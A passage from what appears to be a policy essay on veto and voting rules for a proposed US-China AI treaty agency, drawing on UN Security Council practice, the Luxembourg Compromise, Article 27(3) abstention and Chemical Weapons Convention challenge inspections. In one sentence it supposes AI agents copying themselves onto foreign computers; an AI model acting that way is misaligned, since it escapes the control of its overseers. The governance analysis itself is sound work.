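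Inspections are easier to separate because a treaty can set numerical limits instead of relying on adjectives, as the Charter did. It might allow inspectors to visit each declared site up to four times a year and class a fifth visit, or any visit to an undeclared site, as a challenge inspection. Hammarskjöld's test is also useful here, because an inspector who counts chips is doing a different job from one who copies a model's code, whatever the treaty calls the visit. The treaty therefore needs to list the permitted tasks as exactly as it lists the sites.

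Emergency limits are harder to specify, since nobody can write down in advance what a dangerous new model will look like. The treaty can still limit the damage from a bad decision. It might let a majority suspend training above a fixed size for thirty days, at most once a year. Any longer suspension could be vetoed, so each government would know the most it could lose.

Even decisions about membership can be hard to classify, as a 1971 dispute at the UN showed. A permanent member can veto the admission or expulsion of a UN member. But the General Assembly replaced the Nationalist delegates with Beijing's by treating the dispute as a question of who represented China, which no state could veto. The United States tried to have the Assembly declare that removing the Nationalists required a two-thirds majority, but lost that preliminary vote 55 to 59.

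### Who settles a dispute over class

A limited veto becomes a general one if its holder can decide which questions it covers. The double veto worked this way, and so would a right to veto anything a state declared to be a vital interest. The treaty therefore needs some other way to settle disputes over whether the veto applies.

An advantage of a closed list is that governments agree to it before they know whom a particular entry will hurt, but they may leave something out. Five years after signing, the agency might need a rule on AI agents that copy themselves onto foreign computers, which the treaty doesn't mention. The Charter makes anything unlisted subject to the veto. An AI treaty could do the reverse, by listing the decisions that the United States and China can veto and leaving the rest to a majority. That would keep the agency working as the technology changed, but both governments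 would give up a veto over things they could not foresee. They would probably accept this only if they could veto any new binding duty.

The chair can rule quickly, which matters a great deal in a crisis, but the ruling depends on who is presiding. On a council of fifteen where overruling the chair takes nine votes, a ruling survives if seven members decline to vote against it, and a government could wait for a month when a friendly member presides. The agency's head could make the rulings instead, but that would give the United States and China another reason to fight over the appointment.

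A court would be more impartial, and the World Court has settled one dispute over the Council's voting. South Africa argued that a resolution on Namibia was invalid because permanent members had abstained. In June 1971 the Court answered that UN members had generally accepted the practice of not counting an abstention as a veto. But the opinion took almost eleven months, and the Court gives one only on request. In 1950 the Council ignored Nationalist China's offer to go to the Court. The United States and China also have reasons to distrust foreign judges after the Nicaragua and South China Sea cases.

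If a court settled disputes over which decisions can be vetoed, the most important rule would be the one for what happens while a case is pending. Suppose China says that a visit to one of its data centres is a challenge inspection, which it can veto, and the agency says the visit is routine. If the inspectors have to wait eleven months for a ruling, China has in effect vetoed the visit, since it could move the chips in a few days. If they go in at once and the court later sides with China, they will already have seen what China had the right to keep from them. A compromise would be to let the inspectors in immediately but have them seal their findings for the week or two it would take a small panel of judges, appointed in advance, to rule. The panel could not undo the intrusion, but it could keep the findings from the other members, and China could not use the dispute to gain time to move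 the chips.

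## Vetoes for vital national interests: the Luxembourg Compromise

Members can use lists, chairs or courts to settle when a veto applies, but only if they want the question settled. In January 1966 the six members of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, went back to work while still disagreeing about whether a government could block a decision that threatened its "very important interests". For about twenty years this Luxembourg Compromise gave governments something close to a veto, although the treaty allowed the others to outvote them.

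The United States and China might find a similar arrangement attractive in an AI agency. A majority would decide ordinary business, and a veto would remain available for vital matters, which no one would have to define.

### The empty chair

The Community's founding treaty, signed in Rome in 1957, scheduled many decisions to move from unanimity to qualified majority voting on 1 January 1966. Under this system, France, West Germany and Italy would have four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, would need 12 of the 17 votes. The other five members had 13 votes, so together they could outvote France. France could block a proposal with the help of any one of them except Luxembourg.

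President Charles de Gaulle opposed both this and a plan to give the Commission and the European Parliament more power over the budget. According to CVCE's *The Luxembourg Compromise (January 1966)*, France feared that a majority would challenge the common agricultural policy, which it had persuaded its partners to accept with great difficulty. When talks on farm finance failed at the end of June 1965, France recalled its representative from Brussels and stopped attending the Council of Ministers, where the governments vote.

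The boycott lasted until January. France was isolated and worried about its economy, and its partners wanted it back. The six foreign ministers then agreed on a text of four paragraphs, reproduced in Hansard (1974), the record of the British Parliament. Under this text, when a member's very important interests were at stake, ministers would try to find, within a reasonable time, a solution that everyone could accept. France added that the discussion must continue until they found one. All six noted that they disagreed about what to do if they failed, and that this disagreement need not stop the Community's work.

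The Luxembourg Compromise had no treaty force. Roy Hattersley, a British minister, told Parliament in 1974 that it was a "practical understanding" that changed no article of the treaties. It didn't define a very important interest or appoint anyone to judge one, so each government judged its own, as the United States did under the Connally reservation. But France's five partners had promised only to look for agreement, so a government's claim would work as a veto only if enough other governments chose to respect it.

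### Claiming a vital interest

A minister who expected to lose a vote would tell the Council that a very important national interest was at stake, and the chair might then decide not to call the vote. In July 1978 Britain said it could not accept a majority decision on fisheries agreements with Sweden and the Faroe Islands, and the German chair let the matter drop, according to a later ministerial answer in Hansard. If the chair did call a vote, sympathetic governments could refuse to vote, which had the same effect as voting no because a proposal needed a fixed number of votes in favour.

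By the 1980s the Community had ten members with 63 votes in total, and a proposal needed 45 to pass. Two disputes over farm prices had opposite results.

| | May 1982 | June 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Government claiming a vital interest | Britain | West Germany |
| Governments supporting the claim | Denmark, Greece | Britain, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland |
| Votes available for the proposal | 45 | 22 |
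| Result | Adopted | Not adopted |

In 1982 Britain was holding up the annual increase in farm prices to reduce its contribution to the Community's budget. The other nine governments had already agreed on the prices. On 18 May seven of them adopted the regulations over Britain's objection, which a British government brief held by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation (1982) called unprecedented. The seven had exactly the 45 votes they needed, so the regulations would have failed if even Luxembourg, with two votes, had respected Britain's claim to a veto.

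France voted with the majority, even though it had invented the doctrine. It held that Britain's vital interest lay in the budget, not in milk or cereal prices. Officials in Brussels had little sympathy either, and complained that Britain was immobilising the Community, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *EC's new policy on food prices sets British teeth on edge*.

Britain had no legal remedy. Douglas Hurd, a Foreign Office minister, protested in Hansard (1982) that the Community had followed a consistent practice for 16 years. A few weeks later his colleague Malcolm Rifkind had to tell Parliament that the Compromise was "not a legal document" (Hansard (1982)). The opposition wanted to withhold payments to the Community, but Margaret Thatcher's government stayed, kept bargaining, and won a budget rebate in 1984.

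Three years after the British defeat, West Germany invoked the Compromise against a 1.8% cut in cereal and rapeseed prices. The chair called a vote anyway, but five other governments, including Britain's, refused to take part. Britain's agriculture minister supported the cut and told Parliament that he regretted the failure to agree on "sensible price arrangements" (Hansard (1985)), but he had helped to block it because Britain might want the same protection later. Three permanent members of the Security Council had made a similar choice in 1948, when they let a Soviet double veto stand.

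Germany's veto blocked a Council decision on cereal prices, so the Commission, which had proposed the cut, had to manage the market itself. A government that blocks a decision can still lose if an opponent controls the default outcome.

### Whether it slowed European law-making

Many historians blame the Compromise for two decades of near-paralysis. CVCE says that governments came to use it over minor issues and made unanimity the normal way of deciding. As with the Security Council's vetoes, counting formal claims can't show how much the Compromise obstructed decisions, because the threat alone may stop a proposal. Anthony Teasdale estimated that governments invoked the Compromise only about ten times in its first 15 years, but thought that hundreds of proposals had failed in that period.

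Jonathan Golub, in *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999), tested this by measuring how long the Council took to adopt directives, laws that set goals for member states to meet, using 1,262 proposals made between 1974 and 1995. If the Compromise had turned majority voting into unanimity, proposals under the two rules should have taken about equally long. But in 1974–79, proposals subject to majority voting took 74% less time than those requiring unanimity. The median time for all new proposals also fell from 1,177 days to 236 between 1974 and 1978, when the Council was supposedly paralysed.

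Delays grew sharply after 1979, and the advantage of majority voting shrank to 13%. Golub attributes this to Thatcher, who threatened to obstruct the Community until she got money back. He also found that giving the European Parliament a larger role after 1987 slowed decisions more than the wider use of majority voting sped them up.

Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, objected that directives made up less than a fifth of the Community's laws and that Golub had not allowed for differences between policy areas. They analysed 5,183 proposals for all kinds of binding law from 1984 to 1994. After allowing for policy area, they found an even larger gap, with proposals under unanimity pending more than 4.8 times as long. But their data start too late to show how the Compromise worked in the 1970s.

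Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, found serious faults in all four earlier studies that had used survival analysis, and again concluded that majority voting was faster. König (2008), in *Analysing the Process of EU Legislative Decision-Making*, replied that several of Golub's other results had changed from one paper to the next. He also pointed out that a variable marking the years after 1979 can't separate Thatcher's influence from everything else that happened in those years.

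The two sides agree that proposals under majority rules passed faster, but they may be wrong to credit the voting rule. The treaty's drafters chose which subjects needed unanimity, and probably reserved it for those on which governments were most likely to quarrel. Häge, in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* (2012), concluded that the effect of changing the voting rule is practically impossible to isolate, because real cases vary too little in the ways that would help.

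Golub's statistical model, which covers 1,141 proposals, also excludes the 121 that the Commission withdrew. The Commission may have withdrawn some of those 121 because of a threatened veto.

At a summit in Paris in December 1974, the heads of government tried to abandon the Compromise by renouncing the practice of requiring unanimity on every question. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, promptly assured Parliament that nothing had changed. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, compared 1,616 proposals from the two years before the summit and the two years after, and found no significant effect. They infer that renouncing the Compromise made little difference because it had never had much effect. But governments may simply have ignored the announcement, which would produce the same result.

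Their case studies show that governments could also restore unanimity without any minister having to claim a vital interest. The Commission proposed many changes to farm tariffs under a treaty article that allowed majority voting. Before the summit, the Council moved ten of 11 such proposals to an article requiring unanimity, and afterwards it moved nine of ten.

In one of these cases, from 1975, Ireland alone opposed lower tariffs on several kinds of fish. A Commission official wrote that the prospect of a vote had hastened agreement. The Council agreed on the measure without outvoting Ireland, which gave way on fresh salmon but won tariffs of 15% instead of 12% on mackerel and 12% instead of 8% on herring.

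On this evidence, the Compromise did not bring the Community to a halt. It may well have stopped some of the most contentious proposals, but that would hardly show in averages over hundreds of directives.

### From the Compromise to the emergency brake

The Single European Act, a treaty that took effect in July 1987, greatly widened majority voting so that the Community could complete its common market. By 1988 majority voting applied to more than 80% of new proposals for directives. The Council also changed its procedure in July 1987 to let a majority of members force a vote, so a sympathetic chair could no longer protect a government by delaying one. Schulz and König consider that the Act effectively abolished the Compromise, though no treaty ever repealed it.

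Later treaties included narrower written versions of this veto, which lawyers call emergency brakes. In the few areas of foreign policy that allow majority voting, a government can stop a vote for "vital and stated reasons of national policy". The EU's foreign policy chief then looks for a solution. If that fails, a qualified majority of ministers can send the matter to the European Council, where the heads of government decide unanimously.

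Under the brake in criminal law, which dates from the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, a government that thinks a draft directive would affect fundamental aspects of its justice system can refer it to the heads of government, which suspends the draft for up to four months. If they agree, the draft returns to the ministers; otherwise, at least nine countries can adopt it among themselves.

These clauses correct some of the faults of the 1966 compromise. An objecting government has to give a reason and defend it before other leaders, and the criminal-law version lets willing countries go ahead without the objector. But the objecting government still judges its own interest, and its partners cannot make it accept the law.

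### The unanimity dispute in 2025 and 2026

Most EU foreign policy decisions still need the agreement of all 27 governments. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister until 2026, repeatedly blocked or delayed them, especially on Ukraine. In 2025 the other 26 leaders several times issued statements on Ukraine without him. That December the EU used a treaty article on economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority, to keep Russia's central bank assets frozen indefinitely. Until then the freeze had to be renewed every six months, and Hungary could have ended it by refusing. The Council had made a similar change in the 1970s, when it switched the legal basis of farm tariffs to restore a veto.

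Orbán lost power in April 2026, but the dispute continued. In September, 11 countries, including France and Germany, asked the EU's foreign policy chief to explore more majority voting. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* reports that they also wanted governments to abstain more often instead of blocking, and to stop linking foreign policy to unrelated disputes. The treaty already allows the European Council to extend majority voting in foreign policy, except on military matters, but the decision must be unanimous. Any of the other 16 member states could therefore block the change.

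Sixty years after France ended its boycott of the Council, governments are still creating vetoes beyond those in the treaties. In October 2026 Nikolaos Tzifakis pointed out, in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?*, that the treaties don't require unanimity at the intermediate stages of membership talks. Governments wrote that requirement into the negotiating framework for each candidate country.

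### What would remain between two rivals

Suppose an AI agency had a 15-member council that needed nine votes for a decision, with no formal vetoes but a Luxembourg-style understanding among its members. To block a decision by claiming a vital interest, China would need six other members to withhold their votes. Britain protected West Germany in 1985 because both had farmers and either might be outvoted next. Brazil or Kenya would have less reason to protect China from a limit on frontier training, since neither has a frontier developer that might need the same protection. They might be more willing to help China block inspections or reporting rules, which could affect them too.

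European governments could also expect later concessions in return for their own. The Community was adopting almost 300 laws a year in the mid-1970s and more than 500 a decade later, according to Schulz and König, so a government that gave way on milk could ask for something on fish soon afterwards. An AI agency might vote on its training limit only once a year. If the United States or China expected the winner of the AI race to gain a lasting advantage, no later favour would make up for losing that vote, as in Maggi and Morelli's model.

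The consequences of being overruled would differ too. Britain lost a vote on farm prices and stayed in a market it needed. A Chinese or American government might leave the agency if it relied on an unwritten understanding and nine members then outvoted it. Knowing this, the other members might never dare to outvote either country, and the understanding would become a full veto. The understanding would have no role in a council of only two members, because no third government could decide whether a claim of vital interest deserved respect.

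The vagueness that helped in 1966 would also be hard to preserve through ratification. It let de Gaulle say he had kept a veto while his partners said the treaty was intact. Ministers issued their text as a communiqué, so no parliament had to approve it. American senators voting on a new treaty would ask whether the agency could outvote the United States, and would probably write their own answer into the resolution of consent. China could then insist on the same wording. The Compromise brought back a country that had already joined and had a great deal to lose by leaving, so it is a better model for rescuing an agency in a crisis than for persuading two great powers to found one.

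The written brake is more promising for decisions less important than training limits. Suppose a majority required companies to report serious AI incidents within 24 hours, and the United States objected that this would expose military work. It could state its reasons and suspend the rule while the American and Chinese presidents discussed it. The suspension would last 30 days rather than four months, because AI changes quickly. If the presidents failed to agree, any nine members could apply the rule among themselves. The United States would not be bound by it, but the others would still get one another's reports.

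The same procedure would not save a training limit, which would achieve little if it did not bind American or Chinese companies. For that decision, the brake would amount to a veto delayed by a month, though the two presidents could use the month to trade the limit for something else, such as access to chips.

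## Making veto holders abstain or hold back

Europe's emergency brakes let each government judge its own case. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter is meant to prevent this for some decisions by requiring a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. If an AI agency had a working version of this rule, neither China nor the United States could veto an inspection of its own laboratories.

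### The duty to abstain

The duty applies mainly to decisions under Chapter VI of the Charter, which lets the Council investigate disputes and recommend ways to settle them. It does not apply to decisions under Chapter VII, which lets the Council order sanctions or force. On paper, a permanent member accused of wrongdoing can therefore veto punishment of itself but not an inquiry into what it did.

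Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) lists the conditions for a Council member's duty to abstain. The decision must be substantive and concern peaceful settlement, a dispute must exist, and the member must be a party to it. A government that wants to keep its vote can claim that any one of these conditions is not met.

At first some governments abstained even when they had an excuse not to. In February 1946 Britain and France denied that they had a dispute with Syria and Lebanon over the troops they kept there. They abstained anyway, and France said it had meant to set an example.

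Britain abstained 13 more times in 1947, twice on its own complaint against Albania over mines that had damaged British warships and 11 times on Egypt's complaint about British troops. India and Pakistan abstained on resolutions about their own conflict while they sat on the Council in the early 1950s. In June 1960 Argentina cited Article 27(3) and did not take part in a vote on Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory. Security Council Report counts this as the last abstention under the rule.

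By then, most governments in the same position were voting instead of abstaining. Security Council Report cites the legal scholar Enrico Milano, who found that governments complied eight times between 1946 and 1951 and failed to comply 16 times between 1952 and 1990. Britain and France are the only permanent members that have clearly applied the rule to themselves. The United States came closest in 1978, when the Council criticised it for admitting Ian Smith, the leader of Southern Rhodesia's white-minority government, and the American delegate abstained "in the spirit" of the article.

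### How governments kept their votes

A veto holder can keep its vote by treating the matter as a threat to peace under Chapter VII. The United States, Britain and France did this in 1948 when they complained about the Soviet blockade of Berlin. All four occupying powers then voted on a draft resolution to end the crisis, and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

A government can also avoid abstaining by calling the dispute a "situation", a looser term in the Charter. In 1976 France vetoed a draft resolution against its planned referendum on Mayotte, an island that the newly independent Comoros claimed. Several elected members objected that France was a party to the dispute. The French delegate replied that the Council had never thought a government should lose its vote in situations of this sort. The Council's president then explained that members had to challenge a government's right to vote before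 the vote took place, so the French veto stood.

A timely challenge would face a harder obstacle. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the World Court said the Council must first determine that a dispute exists and that certain members are parties to it. A permanent member could claim that this determination was itself substantive and veto it, as in the double vetoes of the 1940s. Nobody has tested this, because the Council has never formally voted on whether a member must abstain.

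The jurist Hans Kelsen argued in 1950 that a vote cast in breach of the duty to abstain was illegal and should not count. To apply his view, the Security Council would have to declare a resolution adopted although a permanent member had voted against it. The other permanent members would have to accept this, knowing that their own votes might not count next time.

### Attempts to revive the rule

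Russia's veto on Crimea in March 2014 should have been an easy case for Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council decisions under Chapter VI. Sievers and Daws (2017), in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)*, point out that the draft resolution urged the parties to resolve "this dispute" through direct political dialogue, which placed it within Chapter VI. No Council member said that Russia had to abstain. Security Council Report suggests that the other four permanent members may have kept quiet to protect their own votes in future disputes.

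In February 2022 the sponsors of the draft Security Council resolution on Russia's invasion of Ukraine removed a reference to Chapter VII and replaced "condemns" with "deplores" to attract more support. These changes also strengthened the argument that Russia had to abstain, but only Norway raised it, and only after Russia had vetoed the draft.

A later case came closer to what an AI agency might face. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a state that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council. In October 2022 Russia made the first such complaint, accusing the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. It proposed that a commission of all 15 Council members investigate within four weeks.

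The United States, as the accused, and Russia, as the accuser, both had a strong case for abstaining, since an investigation normally comes under Chapter VI, but both voted. Russia and China supported the inquiry, the United States, Britain and France opposed it, and the ten elected members abstained, several of them because they thought Russia had no credible evidence. The United States could have abstained without risking the draft's adoption, because it was seven votes short and two other permanent members opposed it. But abstaining would have set a precedent for cases in which the US vote mattered.

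Governments outside the Council have since pressed harder. In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on reforming international cooperation, which calls for full adherence to Article 27(3). In a November 2025 debate on the Council's working methods, nine speakers from outside the Council asked for the same thing, but no Council member did.

The obligatory abstention rule is probably still law. *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) concludes that states have not tacitly agreed to abandon it, partly because so many keep invoking it. Security Council Report suggests that sponsors could cite Chapter VI in their drafts, or that the General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion. Either step might reduce the ambiguity, but a permanent member could still vote, and someone would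 have to refuse to count its vote.

A broader reading of "party" would cover more vetoes but meet more resistance. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *The Judge Who Armed the War*, argues that Russia's involvement in Sudan's civil war obliged it to abstain in November 2024, when it alone voted against a draft calling for an end to the fighting. By similar reasoning, the United States might have to abstain on many drafts about Israel, which it arms. A government that feared losing its vote whenever a draft concerned an ally it supplied would have good reason to leave the abstention rule unused.

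### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a much better rule for keeping an accused government from blocking an inspection. Under Article IX, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The request goes to the executive council and the director-general, who checks that it contains the required information and starts preparing the inspection. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border.

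The inspection goes ahead unless, within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all the executive council's members vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Neither the state that made the request nor the state it accuses may take part in the decision.

Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes on the 41-member council. If the accuser and the accused both have seats, those votes must come from the other 39 members, so the inspection goes ahead if nine of them decline to vote against it.

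This rule avoids the difficulties that undermined Article 27(3). Nobody has to decide whether a dispute exists or who is a party to it, because the request names both states. The accused state can't gain time by contesting the rule, because the inspectors go in if the decision is delayed. Even if it insisted on voting, it would add only one vote to the 31 needed.

The accused state keeps some control once the inspectors arrive. It can protect sensitive installations and confidential data unrelated to the Convention, and it can turn away an observer from the accusing state, though the inspectors' report must record the refusal. Both states can take part when the council later reviews the report, so they are barred only from the vote on stopping the inspection.

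No government used the challenge inspection procedure in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2025, the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), published by the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the Convention, was still describing preparations for an inspection. Later that year, the OPCW's director-general reminded its executive council that staff cannot start an investigation themselves (OPCW, 2025), so one can begin only if a government is willing to ask for it.

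In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. Governments may avoid such requests because the accuser has to reveal some of what it knows, it will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and the accused may respond with a request of its own. Some officials and analysts have worried that a procedure nobody uses will stop deterring anyone.

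The lack of requests also leaves the voting rule untested. It might fail if a great power refused access. But no government has had the chance to defeat it by voting, whereas permanent members have defeated Article 27(3) that way many times.

### Promises not to use the veto

Other governments have asked the permanent members to limit their vetoes voluntarily. In 2001 a commission set up by Canada proposed that they not block military action to protect civilians when a majority supported it and their own "vital state interests" were not involved. A UN summit in 2005 left out any call for restraint, reportedly because of pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

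Two pledges followed in 2015, while the Council was deadlocked over Syria. France and Mexico proposed that the five permanent members collectively agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. The ACT Group, a coalition of smaller states that wants a more accountable Council, wrote a code of conduct for all UN members. Its signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

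| Pledge | Supporters | Permanent members that signed |
|---|---|---|
| French and Mexican declaration | 118 states (May 2026) | France |
| Code of conduct | 130 UN members and two observer states (March 2026) | France and Britain |

The declaration is still gaining support. It had 107 supporters in March 2026, and 11 African countries joined in May, according to Yeni Şafak's *11 African nations join France-Mexico push to curb UN veto*. Saldaña's *Mexico and France Agree to Insist on Initiative to Limit the Veto* (2026) reports that the two countries' foreign ministers agreed in July to seek more supporters. Support for the code of conduct has hardly grown since January 2024, when the ACT Group's *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2024) had 130 names.

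There is no good evidence that either pledge has changed a permanent member's vote. France and Britain had stopped casting vetoes long before they signed, and Russia, China and the United States signed neither. The code could still affect elected members, who have no veto but whose votes can help a draft reach the nine it needs.

The United States made a looser promise of its own in September 2022, when President Joe Biden told the General Assembly that permanent members should use the veto only in rare, extraordinary situations. UN records show an American delegate making the same commitment in a later debate. The United States has since used its veto repeatedly over the Gaza war, and once to block a draft resolution on admitting Palestine to the UN. Its promise was no more specific than that and appointed no one else to judge, so it could call each of these situations extraordinary.

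The code has a similar weakness. Britain made the word "credible" a condition of its support, and each signatory decides for itself which draft resolutions are credible. France has considered letting the Secretary-General identify mass atrocities, either independently or at the request of other officials or of about 50 states. This would take the judgement away from the government that wants to cast a veto, but that government could still ignore the Secretary-General's finding.

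### A debate after every veto

The UN General Assembly cannot overrule a veto, but since 2022 it has made permanent members face a public discussion of each one. The resolution behind this change, *Standing mandate for a General Assembly debate when a veto is cast* (2022), requires the Assembly to meet within ten working days of a veto unless it is already discussing the same matter in an emergency special session. It also invites the Security Council to send a report on the veto at least 72 hours before the meeting.

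The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Liechtenstein led the effort, and the 83 co-sponsors included the United States, Britain and France but neither China nor Russia. Security Council Report suggests that the three Western powers had little to lose, since Britain and France no longer used their vetoes and the Assembly already debated Israel, the subject of many American vetoes. The resolution also drew attention to Russia's conduct.

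A government that casts a veto gets an early place on the Assembly's list of speakers. It does not have to speak, but up to March 2026 every vetoing government had done so. Global Issues reported that when the Assembly discussed the veto on Iran in October 2026, China's delegate blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on American strikes during negotiations. China used the debate to defend its vote and gave no sign of reconsidering it.

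United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) counts 14 debates under the resolution and six other cases that went to emergency sessions. The Assembly did not adopt a resolution in any of the 14 debates, though it did in some of the emergency sessions. The debate on Iran brought the number of debates to 15. Since September 2025 the Assembly has asked its president to recommend further action after each debate, which might eventually lead to action beyond the debates themselves.

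Security Council Report concludes that the debates have not curtailed veto use. Vetoes blocked 18 proposals from 2016 to 2021, or three a year. They blocked 23 in the four and a half years between the resolution's adoption and the end of October 2026, or about five a year. Twelve of those 23 concerned Ukraine or Gaza, so the increase reflects the wars more than the debates. The resolution may have prevented a few vetoes, but nobody has shown that it did.

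Some diplomats see signs that the Assembly's debates on vetoes have influence. After Russia vetoed a draft on aid to Syria in July 2022, the Council agreed on a different text, and Denmark credited the united voice of the ten elected members. But Denmark said this in the Assembly's debate on the veto, which took place after the Council had agreed. The prospect of the debate might have helped, though the approaching end of the aid operation was a more obvious reason to settle.

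### If the accused laboratory is American or Chinese

Suppose an AI agency has a 15-member council that needs nine votes to approve an inspection, and the United States asks it to inspect a data centre in China. The table compares what it would take to block the inspection under three voting rules.

| Rule | Can China block the inspection alone? | Votes or abstentions needed from the 13 other members to block it |
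|---|---|---|
| Nine votes to approve, with American and Chinese vetoes | Yes | None |
| The same, but parties to the dispute must abstain | No | Five members withhold their votes |
| The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it, and neither state takes part | No | Twelve members vote against it |

A duty to abstain would remove both vetoes in a dispute between the United States and China only if somebody could enforce it. China might argue that the request concerned a situation rather than a dispute, or that the data centre belonged to a private company and the Chinese government was not a party. Those arguments would fail under a rule copied from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

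The treaty would need to adapt that rule for companies that work abroad. If an American laboratory trained a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the host country would be the inspected state, and the United States might keep its vote. The treaty could close this gap by also barring the country where the laboratory's parent company has its headquarters from voting.

An abstention rule would also have to work differently in a council of two. The MIRI draft requires American and Chinese consent to a challenge inspection, and if both had to abstain, nobody would be left to give it. The inspection would have to go ahead automatically once the agency's head had checked the request. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year for each country would then be the main protection against abuse.

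The United States and China have both accepted this voting rule for chemical weapons, but an AI laboratory has more to hide from inspectors than most chemical plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, whereas an AI company's most valuable secrets, its training code and the model itself, might be the evidence inspectors needed. The two governments would probably insist on strict limits on what inspectors could see or copy before they gave up their votes on whether inspectors could enter.

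Even if a rule legally required the United States and China not to veto an inspection, they could still keep inspectors out of the building. A 1998 law already lets an American president refuse a chemical inspection, whatever the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. The Convention does make inspectors report how much access they received, so an AI agency with the same requirement would at least have an official record of a refusal. If China could veto the inspection, the agency might never send inspectors, and it would then have no refusal to record.

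Neither a pledge nor a debate would bind an accused government in this way. The 2015 pledges cover mass atrocities, and the United States and China declined to sign them even though few such atrocities threatened their security. They would be less likely to keep a promise not to protect a leading laboratory. A debate within ten working days would embarrass them, and an American company might worry about losing foreign customers. But the owners of a hidden data centre could move its chips before the debate began.

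Barring an accused state from voting on penalties as well as inspections would be much riskier. Japan left the League of Nations over a judgment it could not block. An AI treaty could instead bar the accused state from voting on inspections but let it veto sanctions, roughly the division that Article 27(3) of the UN Charter makes on paper. The United States or China could still block sanctions against itself, but the other members would have the inspectors' findings when deciding whether to restrict chip sales or take other measures of their own.

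## Vetoes over appointments: the UN Secretary-General and the WTO's judges

Even if an AI treaty barred China from voting on an inspection of its own laboratory, China might still prevent the inspection by blocking the appointment of anyone who could order it. This could happen if the treaty required a director-general to check each inspection request, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, and let the United States and China veto candidates for that post, as the MIRI draft does.

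The UN and the WTO both have this weakness. In early December 2026 the UN was weeks away from having no Secretary-General, and the WTO had been without appeal judges for six years.

### How the Security Council chooses a Secretary-General

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General "upon the recommendation of the Security Council". The recommendation is a substantive decision, so any permanent member can veto it. In 1946 the Assembly asked the Council to put forward only one name, and it has never rejected the Council's choice, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

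Before the formal vote, Council members hold secret straw polls in which they mark each candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". When all the ballots look alike, a candidate with two "discourage" votes cannot tell whether either came from a permanent member, which could veto the appointment. The Council can reveal this by giving the permanent members red ballots.

A red "discourage" is only a warning, because the government that cast it can still relent or abstain in the formal vote. But if a candidate withdraws because of it, a permanent member has blocked the appointment without a recorded veto or the General Assembly debate that now follows every formal veto. The Council doesn't publish the straw poll results, though they leak quickly.

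### Deadlocks from 1950 to 1996

Trygve Lie of Norway, the first Secretary-General, supported the UN's intervention in Korea, and in October 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a second term for him. The United States threatened to veto anybody else. The General Assembly then voted 46 to 5, with eight abstentions, to extend Lie's term by three years without a new recommendation from the Security Council. The Assembly relied on the recommendation the Council had made for Lie's first term, as IANS's *UN may need contingency plan* (2026) explains.

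The extension kept the post filled, but the Soviet Union called it illegal and refused to deal with Lie as Secretary-General. He announced his resignation in November 1952. His experience is the best argument for giving great powers a veto over who heads an organisation, since a leader who takes office against a great power's wishes may be of little use in dealing with it.

Dag Hammarskjöld's death in a plane crash in September 1961 left the UN without a Secretary-General. The Soviet Union had been demanding that three officials replace the Secretary-General, one each from the Western, communist and non-aligned countries, and that they act only when all three agreed. This would have given each official a veto within the UN's staff. After six weeks of talks, the governments instead made U Thant of Burma acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term.

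IANS attributes the temporary title to France, which resented Thant's sympathy for Algerian independence and dropped its objection a year later. Thant could still do the job as acting head, and he helped mediate between Washington and Moscow during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

In 1981 Kurt Waldheim of Austria wanted a third term. China wanted a Secretary-General from a developing country and favored his main rival, Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania. China vetoed Waldheim in 16 ballots, while the United States repeatedly vetoed Salim. Both men stood aside in December. Olara Otunnu, the Ugandan ambassador presiding over the Council that month, then held a straw poll on the remaining candidates, and the Council chose Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru, also a developing country.

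The United States used its veto more decisively in November 1996, when it alone voted against a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt and the other fourteen Council members voted in favor. Bill Clinton's administration considered him an obstacle to reform, and he was unpopular in Congress, which was holding back money the United States owed the UN. African governments eventually put forward other candidates. France at first opposed Kofi Annan of Ghana in the straw polls but gave way, and the Council chose him on 13 December.

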